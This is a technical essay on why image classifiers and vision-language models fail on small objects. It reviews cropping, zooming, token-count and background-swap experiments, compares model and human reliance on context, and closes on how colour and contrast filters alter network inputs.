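In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much a good choice of crop could raise accuracy. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each size they cut nine 224-by-224-pixel squares, centred on the cells of a 3-by-3 grid, and added blank padding where the picture was too small. This gave 324 crops per picture, some zoomed in more than the standard crop and some less. They counted a picture as correctly classified if the network gave the right label for at least one crop.

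Their six models included the 2012 convolutional network AlexNet, ResNet-50, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions and classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. They used ImageNet photographs and two sets of renditions, depictions of objects rather than photographs of the real thing. ImageNet-R covers 200 of the ImageNet classes in many styles, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches of all 1,000.

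| Model | ImageNet, standard crop | ImageNet, best of 324 | ImageNet-R, standard crop | ImageNet-R, best of 324 | ImageNet-Sketch, standard crop | ImageNet-Sketch, best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 90.0% | 21.1% | 55.5% | 10.1% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 96.8% | 35.4% | 68.8% | 22.9% | 47.6% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 96.8% | 87.7% | 99.2% | 58.2% | 89.0% |
| 324 different random guesses | | 32.4% | | 100% | | 32.4% |

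The figures for the best crop are upper bounds, because only someone who already knows the label can pick that crop. They count a correct prediction even if the crop leaves the object out, and they can rise just because a network's predictions vary between crops. Anyone who names 324 of the 1,000 classes at random will include the right one 32.4% of the time, and a network's predictions are much better than random. GoogLeNet's top five predictions already included the label for 93.3% of test images without anyone choosing a crop for it. If small changes in framing make a network switch among its likeliest classes, it will often predict the label for at least one crop, even if no crop shows the object any better.

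Taesiri and colleagues then kept only the 36 most useful crops. ResNet-50 still reached 94.5%, while random guessing fell to 3.6%. Random guessing therefore cannot explain ResNet-50's accuracy, though switching among likely classes still could.

The bound shows that AlexNet can label nine photographs in ten correctly under some framing, so its errors on those photographs don't prove that it lacks usable features for the class. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that newer networks may owe much of their accuracy to finding the right region, and less to describing it better. Finding the right region can't explain the whole difference, though, because even with the best crop for each image, AlexNet stays 13 points behind ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and 18 points behind on sketches.

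Reframing also helps much less with renditions than with photographs. Of the ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong in the standard crop, about 87% have at least one crop that it gets right. The share is about 52% for ImageNet-R and 32% for sketches. The ImageNet-R figure is more telling because there are more views of each picture (324) than classes (200), so a model that guessed a different class each time would eventually be right. ResNet-50 was wrong in all 324 views for 31% of ImageNet-R pictures, so it must have kept repeating the same few wrong classes.

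The gains shrink when the correct label is unknown. Combining a network's answers over several close-up views raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on both sets of renditions. Zooming out mattered most for the renditions, but always zooming out lowered accuracy on them too. Since no single change of size corrects the errors on renditions, lost signal is at most a small part of why networks misclassify them.

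### Removing the background without enlarging the object

The 324 crops change background and size together. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, separated the two on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Volunteers drew a box around the object in 7,373 of the photographs, and the researchers cropped each object while keeping its size in pixels nearly the same. For example, an object measuring 107 by 73 pixels in the 224-pixel picture went into the network as a 112-by-112 image.

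| Input to ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph at 224 by 224 | 0.0% |
| Crop, object size nearly unchanged | 16.9% |
| Crop at twice that size | 27.0% |
| Crop enlarged to 224 by 224 | 25.2% |

Two thirds of the gain from an ordinary enlarged crop (16.9 of 25.2 points) thus came before any real enlargement. Enlargement mattered more for small objects. When the object's longer side was between a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture's, doubling the crop raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%. When the object's longer side was more than half the picture's, accuracy rose only from 11.9% to 13.8%.

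Some of ResNet-50's 16.9-point gain may come from how the photographs were selected. The collectors kept only those that ResNet-50 got wrong, so it starts at zero and almost any change to the input would correct a few. Li and colleagues did not try random crops for comparison. But the larger ResNeXt-101, which played no part in the selection, also improved, from 5.9% on whole photographs to 34.8% on enlarged crops. Removing the background takes away scenery that may suggest another class, and it also reduces the number of cells in the final average. A 112-pixel input gives ResNet-50 a grid of 16 cells instead of 49, so the object's features count for about three times as much. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

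Many errors also remain when the object is well framed. Li and colleagues collected 3,286 pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies even though the object fills about as much of the frame as in ImageNet. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of these pictures, while the best network scored 49.6% on the full set.

In practice, a program has to find the object before it can crop. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues, 2023) combines CLIP with OWL-ViT, a detector that draws a box around whatever a text prompt names. CLIP first picks the five most likely classes from the whole picture. OWL-ViT looks for each of them, and the program crops around the highest-scoring box, leaving some margin. CLIP then classifies the crop, choosing among the same five classes.

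With the smallest CLIP model and plain class names as prompts, this raised accuracy from 52.8% to 55.2% on the 2,334 photographs in which the object filled at most a fifth of the picture. Accuracy on all 12,419 photographs, including these, stayed at 63.6%, so it must have fallen by about half a point on the others. The largest CLIP model gained 1.2 points on small objects.

Cropping therefore recovered only a small part of the 11-point gap between the small-object photographs and the full set, partly because the method can't choose a class outside CLIP's top five and the detector sometimes misses the object. Small objects may also be harder to classify because they tend to appear in busier scenes. Even without a detector, slight cropping can change CLIP's label. Across ten random crops that each kept at least 90% of the picture's width, only about 60% of photographs received the same label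 every time. Averaging over such crops alone raised accuracy on small objects by 0.6 points.

### Vision-language models miss small objects too

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers questions about them. It receives each image as visual tokens, which usually represent small squares of pixels. Most of these models use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, and they are trained on far more than ImageNet. If they also fail on small objects, convolutional filters and global average pooling can't be the only causes.

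Multimodal language models also have trouble reading small text. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) sorted questions about text in photographs by how much of the picture the answer filled. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered 39.4% of questions correctly when the answer filled less than 0.5% of the picture, and 50.7% when it filled at least 5%. Adding a crop of the correct region raised these figures to 70.0% and 57.0%. With the same kind of crop, GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, gained 9.9 points on the smallest text and 2.6 on the largest.

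The same study measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer. In most layers of four open models, attention concentrated on the correct region about as strongly for wrong answers as for right ones, so the models often failed to read text they had located.

A model can misclassify an object because information is missing, meaning the pixels that reach it no longer determine the answer, or because information is unused, meaning the pixels do determine the answer but the model still gets it wrong. Interpolation can show that information was unused. It enlarges a picture by computing new pixels from their neighbours, so it adds no detail. If it corrects an answer, the information must have been there already. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, or the model may still be unable to use it.

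In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on printed numbers. They drew digits at a font size of 8, just large enough for a person to read, and enlarged them by interpolation up to 5.5 times. Four of five open models read the enlarged digits better, though LLaVA-1.5 changed little. The fifth, Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on large amounts of synthetic text, did not improve. This suggests that the models struggled with small print partly because their training included too few small examples, as was the case for the convolutional networks on digit canvases.

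Newer models still do worse than people on questions about small objects. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on objects of at most 1,024 pixels in driving, aerial and underwater scenes. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 59.0%, while people scored 82.5%. Several of the tasks involve counting or giving coordinates, and the test had no matching questions about large objects, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to size.

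In a rival account, *HiDe*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that zooming works mainly by removing irrelevant background, and that the model doesn't see the object any more clearly. They used V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. Enlarging the whole photograph brought no stable gain in accuracy, and it sometimes did harm on questions about two objects. Accuracy rose steadily when they masked more and more of the background at a fixed resolution, and rose further when they trimmed the blank areas left by the mask.

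### Four kinds of second look

These results are averages over different models, pictures and resolutions, which may explain why they seem to conflict. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) instead examined what it took to correct each individual failure. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on V\*, on a second fine-detail benchmark called ZoomBench, and on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs.

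The model was first shown each picture shrunk to fit a pixel limit. The lowest limit left about one seventeenth of the original's pixels, or about a quarter of its width and height. If the model answered wrongly, the researchers showed it the shrunken picture again, along with a crop from the original of the relevant region, whose location was known. A failure counted as rescued if this crop corrected the answer and a crop of a random region did not. There were 2,753 such failures across all limits.

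They then held the first look fixed and tried four kinds of second look, from least to most demanding. *Reuse* gives the language model the region's visual tokens from the first look again, unchanged. *Isolation* encodes the region again at the same small size with the background masked, or adds a crop of it at that size. *Re-rendering* enlarges the region from the shrunken picture by interpolation, so that the same pixels spread over more tokens. *New pixels* enlarges the region from the original photograph instead. On V\*, a typical region in the shrunken picture measured 56 by 56 pixels, which is 2 by 2 tokens for one of the models. Re-rendering enlarged it to 448 by 448 pixels and 256 tokens.

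Each operation had its own control, in which it was applied to a random region of the same size. This was necessary because a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the object. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) found that interpolating a whole picture to 1.5 times its size made several models more accurate, but enlarging it further made them less accurate. Padding a picture with white on only one axis lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%.

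Ge and colleagues assigned each failure to the simplest second look that corrected it when the control did not. For a question about a dog, isolating the region was enough. One model could not name the colour of a purple bag from the isolated region, although the purple was visible there, but got it right once interpolation had enlarged the same pixels. The model called a spider on a sail a bird with every simpler look and needed new pixels to correct the error.

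| Benchmark and reduction in pixels | Reuse | Isolation | Re-rendering | New pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*, 17-fold | 13% | 22% | 42% | 23% |
| V\*, 4-fold | 24% | 29% | 35% | 12% |
| ZoomBench, 17-fold | 12% | 15% | 32% | 41% |
| ZoomBench, 4-fold | 23% | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| TextVQA, 17-fold | 5% | 10% | 36% | 50% |
| TextVQA, 4-fold | 17% | 20% | 41% | 23% |

The shares are rounded averages over the models. At the 17-fold reduction, 23 to 50% of the rescued failures could be corrected only with new pixels. Re-rendering alone corrected 47 to 73% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 1 to 3% for a random region. The re-rendering figures are higher here than in the table because the table counts a failure under reuse or isolation if either was enough to correct it.

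The share of failures that needed new pixels is an upper limit, since some only needed more enlargement than the standard second look gave. Accuracy kept rising until the region was 6 to 12 times its first size on each side for objects, but levelled off at about 4 times for text. If any degree of enlargement is allowed, 68 to 94% of the rescued failures at the 17-fold reduction needed no new pixels. Interpolating crops from the original to 8 times the first size instead of 4 corrected another 8 to 27 percentage points of the object failures, even though it added no detail.

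So in most of these failures, the models had information they didn't use. But the study covers only failures that zooming in can correct, and there are many others. On ZoomBench at the tightest setting, supplying the true region raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 22% to only 39%. Models also have trouble finding the region. When they had to choose their own box at that setting, it covered the centre of the target for only 19 to 62% of questions, and 33 to 78% of the failures stayed wrong on every second look with those boxes. This is less encouraging than the attention result, perhaps because the pictures were much smaller, or because attending to a region is easier than giving its coordinates.

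### Why the input budget matters

The number of pixels in the first look largely explains the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Each doubling of the reduction in pixels multiplied the odds that correcting a failure required new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. For objects, the target's size had no clear effect on these odds after controlling for the reduction. The same pattern holds when the questions stay the same. Of the 304 questions that zooming corrected at both 17-fold and 4-fold reductions, 45% required new pixels at 17-fold and 16% at 4-fold.

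Near full resolution, little detail is missing for new pixels to add. For InternVL3 on V\*, at a 2.8-fold reduction, reuse and isolation accounted for 71% of the 42 rescued failures, re-rendering for 29% and new pixels for none. Ge and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues' masking result belongs at this end of the resolution scale. At a 17-fold reduction, re-rendering or new pixels accounted for 62% of cases for the same model.

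The two studies also differ in that Liu and colleagues enlarged the whole photograph, while Ge and colleagues enlarged only the region. Enlarging the whole photograph gives the object more tokens but increases the background's tokens in the same proportion, so an object can be too small for the model and still not benefit from a larger photograph.

I would not read the shares for isolation as a clean measure of distraction, though, because the cheapest-first rule favours it.

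 A failure that isolation and re-rendering would both correct counts under isolation. Removing the background also leaves fewer tokens to search, whatever they show.

### Counting the tokens on an object

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, give a measure that anyone can compute before sending a picture to a model. The number of visual tokens along one side of an object is

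$$S = \frac{ms}{t}$$

where $m$ is the object's side in the original picture, in pixels (the square root of width times height), $s$ is the factor by which software rescales the picture, and $t$ is the side of the square that one token covers.

Take an architectural drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels with symbols 74 pixels across, and a model that accepts 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. The whole drawing fits only if

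$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2{,}500 \times 32^2}{11{,}236 \times 7{,}698}} \approx 0.172, \qquad S = \frac{74 \times 0.172}{32} \approx 0.40$$

Each symbol reaches the model about 13 pixels wide, which is 40% of a token's side. The ant happens to cover the same fraction of a cell in GoogLeNet's final grid. The number of tokens grows with the square of $S$, so showing the drawing at $S = 1.5$ would take at least 35,000 tokens. The caller therefore has to split the drawing into several views.

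The $S$ at which a model finds half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 across the models tested, and better models have lower values. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 both receive about 1,090 tokens per image. To reach 90% recall (the share of targets found) and 90% precision on the same test pictures, Gemini 3.8 needed an $S$ of 0.76 and Gemini 4 needed 0.29. The newer model makes better use of the same number of tokens, which again suggests that the older one leaves information unused.

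The number of targets in a picture matters as well as their size. With $S$ held fixed, Qwen3-VL found both targets when a picture contained two, but only 22% of the targets when it contained 96. Splitting a picture into separate views helps with this too, as long as the views don't shrink the objects. On 34 drawings, splitting raised recall from 0.85 to 0.98 for Gemini 4 and from 0.97 to 1.00 for GPT-6.1.

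Commercial services often shrink a photograph before the model receives it. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) reports that a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. Vohra and Xu asked current models 601 questions about small details in large photographs, first with the photograph alone and then with an overview and up to nine overlapping tiles. Tiles raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 11.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 12.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 12.5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mostly because OpenAI's default setting had rejected 215 of the photographs as too large. The model scored 79.0% without tiles on the photographs that were accepted.

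Claude received 304 of the photographs at full size, so the tiles added no pixels, but they still raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 photographs that the service had shrunk, the gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but it suggests that Haiku's errors came mostly from not using detail it had received, while Sonnet's came more often from detail lost when the photographs were shrunk.

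## How surroundings stand in for the object

Cropping corrects some errors by removing the background, so the background must sometimes push a network towards the wrong class. It can also push the network towards the right one, as when a beach makes "swimming trunks" more likely. Both effects arise because the network is trained on labels alone.

### Why training rewards anything that predicts the label

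With global average pooling, the score of class $c$ adds up the channel averages $\bar{x}_d$, each multiplied by its weight $v_{cd}$. If $p_c$ is the resulting probability of the class, training on an image with label $y$ changes each weight in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial v_{cd}} = (t_c - p_c)\,\bar{x}_d$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. If the label is "hockey puck", the "hockey puck" weight of every active channel goes up. The formula is the same for a channel that responds to the puck and one that responds to the ice. Over many images, channels that are equally active in all classes gain nothing overall, while any channel that predicts the label keeps a large weight.

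Training also changes the network less as it becomes more confident. Once the ice has raised the probability of "hockey puck" to 0.95, each further change for that class is a tenth as large as at 0.5. Training therefore does little to teach the network the hard feature after it has learned the easy one.

Take a training set with equal numbers of hockey pucks and golf balls, and a network with two yes-or-no features. The ice feature is on in 95% of the puck photographs and 5% of the golf-ball photographs. The puck feature is on in only 60% of the puck photographs, because pucks are small and often blurred, and in 10% of the others. If the two features are independent within each class, the weights that best fit the labels give

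$$\ln\frac{P(\text{puck})}{P(\text{ball})} = \underbrace{\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}}_{\text{ice: } \pm 2.94} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}\ \text{or}\ \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9}}_{\text{puck feature: } 1.79 \text{ or } -0.81}$$

| Ice feature | Puck feature | Log odds | Probability of "hockey puck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4.74 | 99% |
| on | off | 2.13 | 89% |
| off | on | −1.15 | 24% |
| off | off | −3.76 | 2% |

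The network's top guess depends on whether there is ice in the photograph, and the puck changes only how confident the network is. Relying on the ice gives 95% accuracy on photographs like those in the training set, whereas the puck feature alone would give 75%. But the network misclassifies a puck on a lawn, and it labels an empty rink "hockey puck" with 89% probability.

Now suppose the pucks are large and sharp, so that the puck feature is on in 99% of puck photographs and 1% of the others. The ice is as predictive as before, but a puck on a lawn now gets a probability of 84% and an empty rink 16%. Real networks have thousands of features that aren't independent, but the example leads to a testable prediction that surroundings should matter most for objects that are small or hard to see.

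*Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* points out that people often see an object move while the scene around it stays still, which gives them a chance to learn the two separately. A network that has only seen microwave ovens in kitchens, by contrast, may learn the kitchen as part of the oven.

### Covering the object and synthesising the class

To test whether covering part of a photograph changes the class probability, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across pictures and recorded an eight-layer network's output at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top guess became "tennis ball", for a ball in the same picture. In a photograph of a car, the class probability depended most on a wheel.

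They concluded that the network locates the object. But they show only three photographs, enough to establish that a network can depend on the object but not how often it does. Their pictures of the network's features include a fifth-layer channel that responds to the grass behind objects, so background features were available to the classifier.

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a network's score for one class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. For "dumbbell", they got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

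The arms in the generated picture show that arm-like patterns raise the "dumbbell" score, but not that an arm is necessary for that label or sufficient without a dumbbell. The procedure adds whatever increases the score, however slightly, so even a weakly weighted cue can become prominent.

### Removing the object

A more direct test is to remove the object and measure how well a network can classify what remains. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, covered each object in 289,031 ImageNet photographs with a black box and trained AlexNet on the results. Its top-1 accuracy on new photographs altered the same way was 14.4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size and shape of the black box, but the surroundings clearly carry a good deal of information about the label.

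An ordinary AlexNet, trained on whole photographs, scored only 3.8% on the same blacked-out pictures. It may have learned little from backgrounds because the objects were usually easier to use, or the black boxes may have disrupted features it normally relies on. The 14.4% score therefore measures how much a network can extract from backgrounds, but is weak evidence of how much an ordinary network extracts.

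Zhu and colleagues also merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and tested volunteers on 256 pictures. When the object was blacked out, people named it correctly 18.4% of the time and AlexNet 41.7%. When only the object was visible, people scored 81.3% and AlexNet 75.3%. AlexNet had an advantage in the first comparison because it had been trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out photographs.

A network trained on cropped objects scored 60.8% on crops but 33.4% on whole photographs, where the ordinary network scored 58.2%. The crops contained little background, so the network had little chance to learn misleading associations from it. A drop in accuracy on a new background therefore does not prove that a network has learned such an association, because clutter and a smaller apparent size can also lower accuracy.

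Networks rely on an object's surroundings much more for some classes than for others. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected 15 classes for which the five most influential features of a ResNet-50 all lay outside the object. These classes include sunglasses, snorkel, ski, hockey puck, seat belt and balance beam. Workers outlined the objects, which the researchers then removed in three ways. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer of similar size, each with a new last layer trained to choose among the 15 classes.

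| Picture | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Object's own pixels grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Whole box around the object grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Box filled with a neighbouring patch | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Random guessing would score 6.7%. The high scores are less surprising than they look, because the networks had no "none of these" option and a ski slope is easy to tell from a swimming pool. However, the original transformer, choosing among all 1,000 classes, still identified the missing object in more than half of the pictures, however the researchers had removed it.

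Moayeri and colleagues found a similar result with noise. For both retrained networks, adding noise to the surroundings lowered accuracy more than adding the same amount to the object. Noise can also reveal individual cues that a network relies on. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) reports that noise on the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 percentage points, and noise on the flowers around butterflies lowered it by 21.5. Noise on the other keys lowered accuracy for the space bar by 46.2 points, but a space bar is hard for anyone to identify without a keyboard.

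As expected from the puck example, the objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and less central than those in a comparison set of more typical classes, and the standard test crop sometimes removes them completely. But size and position don't fully explain why models rely on the surroundings. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the dense foliage and green playing fields around them are very easy to detect.

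All of these pictures contain grey patches or noise. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids this by using real photographs that show the cue without the object. It reports that the cue heavily influenced every model trained only on the standard ImageNet set, and attributes this mainly to the training images and secondarily to the classifier.

### Changing the background

Background swaps keep the object and change what is behind it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Because pasting leaves rough edges, they compared two pasted versions, one with a background from a picture of the same class and the other with a background from a picture of a random class.

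ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Pasting the object into a different picture therefore lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and removing the background's information about the class lowered it by another 6.0. Without the same-class control, the whole 20-point drop would have seemed to come from the background's class. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones. The difference was 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes.

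Two larger figures from the same paper need careful interpretation. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class, but this is a worst case over many backgrounds. The result for a single background is more informative. The most effective one, an insect background, made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect". Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. But they count every image that the network got right originally and wrong on a random background, which includes errors caused by the pasting.

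Convolutional networks can learn not to rely on the background. Xiao and colleagues trained one on objects with random backgrounds, and it scored 17.3 points higher on such images than a network trained on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the object. It was less accurate than the other network on unaltered photographs, where the background usually matches the object.

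These swaps didn't vary the size of the object. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied both size and background. They cut out the box around each ImageNet object, used software to fill the hole with plausible scenery, and pasted the box back at different sizes, on its own background or a random one. A box 56 pixels wide covers a sixteenth of the 224-pixel-wide picture, and one 112 pixels wide covers a quarter.

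| Model | 56 pixels, own background | 56 pixels, random | 112 pixels, own background | 112 pixels, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.8% | 11.8% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 59.6% | 20.2% | 79.8% | 67.4% |
| Vision transformer from CLIP | 44.8% | 7.2% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50 after further training | 62.3% | 54.6% | 77.2% | 75.3% |

Placing the object on a random background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 34 points when the object was small and by 17 when it was larger. The other two original models show the same pattern. Without a same-class control, each loss includes the effects of mismatched lighting and more visible edges, but these are unlikely to explain why the loss is twice as large for small objects.

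The last row shows results after Fatima and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of every combination of size, position and background. Its accuracy on small objects with random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%, so most of the information needed was still present in the 56-pixel object. The network may have learned to detect the edges of a pasted rectangle, which wouldn't help it in real photographs. Even so, the result means that the network misclassifies small objects on unfamiliar backgrounds largely because of what it has learned, and only partly because the objects have too few pixels.

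### Animals in new places

The best-known example of a misleading background, a cow on a beach, comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which illustrates the problem with three photographs of cows and a commercial classifier. The paper's experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals trigger as they pass. The background at each camera hardly changes, no photographer chooses the composition, and each place has its own mix of species, so a network can learn to associate a particular bush with coyotes.

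"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network, on pictures from 10 locations in the American Southwest. It then tested the network on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations.

| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping images to the animal halved the gap in error between known and new locations, from 22 percentage points to 11, which supports a substantial role for backgrounds. But the relative increase in error was larger for crops, where error more than doubled at new locations. Some of the remaining gap may come from background left inside each box, and some from differences in lighting, camera type and the angle from which animals approach.

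Background matters in natural scenes too. Some of the misclassified stingrays in ImageNet-A, for example, lie on the shore. Li and colleagues took 100 photographs from that collection and mapped the regions that contributed most to the answers of a related network, ResNeXt-50. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object. This is weaker evidence of reliance on background than it sounds, because if a network names some other thing in the picture, the map should highlight that thing. One of the wrong answers, for example, was "park bench" for a lynx on a wooden structure.

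### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP's training pictures are far more varied than ImageNet's, but their captions often describe the setting too, so training on them does not necessarily weaken associations between objects and their surroundings. The CLIP-based transformer that Fatima and colleagues tested had further training on ImageNet, which might also have restored any that had weakened.

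*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP, without further training, on frames from videos of 400 human actions. Each frame combined a person performing one action with the background from a video of a different action. CLIP's label matched the person's action in 4.3% of frames and the background's in 15.1%, and the newer SigLIP2 gave similar results. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP classified 89.1% of frames as "presenting weather forecast". A single frame conveys little about movement, so the background has more influence here than it would in a photograph of a chair.

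Vision-language models also show the effect. *SpurLens* (2025) compares how often such models recognise an object in photographs with and without an associated cue. For the tench, a freshwater fish, Llama 3.2 scored 22.0 points higher when reeds were present, and GPT-4o-mini 5.3 points higher. For the American alligator, GPT-4o-mini scored 17.3 points higher when water was present. These figures are probably too high, because the method tries 32 candidate cues per class and reports the largest difference, and each difference is based on only 50 photographs with the cue and 50 without.

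*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a way of training CLIP's image encoder to ignore the background behind birds. This training made the encoder better at classifying birds but far worse at classifying scenes and other objects.

### How people use surroundings

People also depend on surroundings, most of all for small objects. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) marked an object's position with a box, showed the picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to name the object in one word. With everything outside the box hidden, people named 14% of the smallest objects, which were 16 to 32 pixels across on a 1,280-by-1,024 screen, and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole scene multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to roughly 66%, and by 1.1 for the largest, to roughly 74%.

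Zhang and colleagues then altered the scene. Moderate blurring did no harm, but cutting the surroundings into 16 pieces and shuffling them reduced the benefit. A texture with the same local statistics as the scene gave no benefit and slightly lowered accuracy. So people mostly used the layout and content of the scene rather than its surface patterns. A background from a different category made them less accurate than no background at all.

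*When Pigs Fly* (2021) reports similar drops in recognition when objects float in the air, appear with objects they are rarely seen with, or are the wrong size. People did worse when an object was enlarged until it was too big for the scene, even though enlarging it should make it easier to recognise.

In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) tested how an object's size affects whether people find it. Sixty people had one second to decide whether a computer-generated scene contained a named object, such as a toothbrush. In some scenes the object was three to four times its proper size. People missed 24% of the giant objects and 12% of the normal ones, even when they looked straight at them. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene by the same factor, people found nearly all the objects, so the extra misses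 came from the mismatch between the object's size and the scene.

Three object detectors were no worse at finding the giant objects than normal-sized ones. But one of them, Faster R-CNN, gave a probability of 0.5 to "cell phone" for a computer keyboard about five times the size of the hand beside it. People rarely made mistakes of this kind. Their expectations about size make them miss some targets in strange scenes, which are uncommon outside laboratories, but also let them quickly dismiss things that are too big or too small to be the target.

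### Too little context or too much

Russakovsky and colleagues credited people's success on small objects to context, but a network can rely too much on some context, such as the presence of water, and ignore other context, such as a keyboard being too big to be a phone. The network that Zhang and colleagues designed to combine an object with its scene gained a factor of 2.5 from context on the smallest objects, compared with 4.7 for people. Every model they tested was less accurate than people on small objects.

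When an object is faint, it is hard to tell whether a network is using context sensibly or relying on a misleading shortcut. "Puck" is a reasonable guess for a barely visible dark speck on ice, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The difference shows when the object is easy to see, because its own features should then outweigh the scene. In Fatima and colleagues' test, accuracy on objects that covered a quarter of the picture still fell by 12 to 25 points on random backgrounds. After retraining, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 2 points, so it could identify most of these objects without the scene, and the original network's additional errors were avoidable.

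A second check is to test networks on pictures that don't contain the object. A beach makes swimming trunks more likely, but the beach alone shouldn't make a network confident that they are there. *Spurious Features Everywhere* tests this with a set of photographs, and ImageNet networks do badly on them.

GoogLeNet's small-object errors meet neither condition, because the objects were present but hard to see. A missed ant could equally result from dilution, from scenery that favoured another class, or from a failure to use scenery that favoured "ant". The size-by-background experiments make the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2014, but they used other networks and pasted objects.

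Sunglasses are among the objects that GoogLeNet missed, and they are also a class in Hard ImageNet. If most training photographs of sunglasses are close-ups of faces, a network may learn to label a large face "sunglasses". In a photograph of a standing person, the glasses are tiny and there is no large face to serve as a cue, so the network can miss them even when nothing in the background is misleading.

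## What changes of colour and contrast do to the network

A photo filter does not change an object's size or surroundings, or move its contours. Yet photographs with altered colour or contrast account for 13 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors in the 2014 comparison. A filter changes nearly all the pixel values the network receives, and whether the network still represents the contours depends on how its layers process the new values. The errors therefore don't prove that the network makes no use of contours.

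### A photo filter as arithmetic

Let each pixel value run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Contrast scaling moves every value towards a mean $m$, or away from it:

$$x' = m + c\,(x - m)$$

With $c = 0.15$, the picture keeps 15% of its contrast. A tone curve applies one function to every value, for example $x' = x^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it raises 0.09 to 0.3 but 0.81 only to 0.9, so shadows brighten a lot and highlights hardly change. A colour matrix $M$ mixes the red, green and blue values at each pixel and may add a constant tint $t$:

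$$\begin{pmatrix} R' \\ G' \\ B' \end{pmatrix} = M \begin{pmatrix} R \\ G \\ B \end{pmatrix} + t$$

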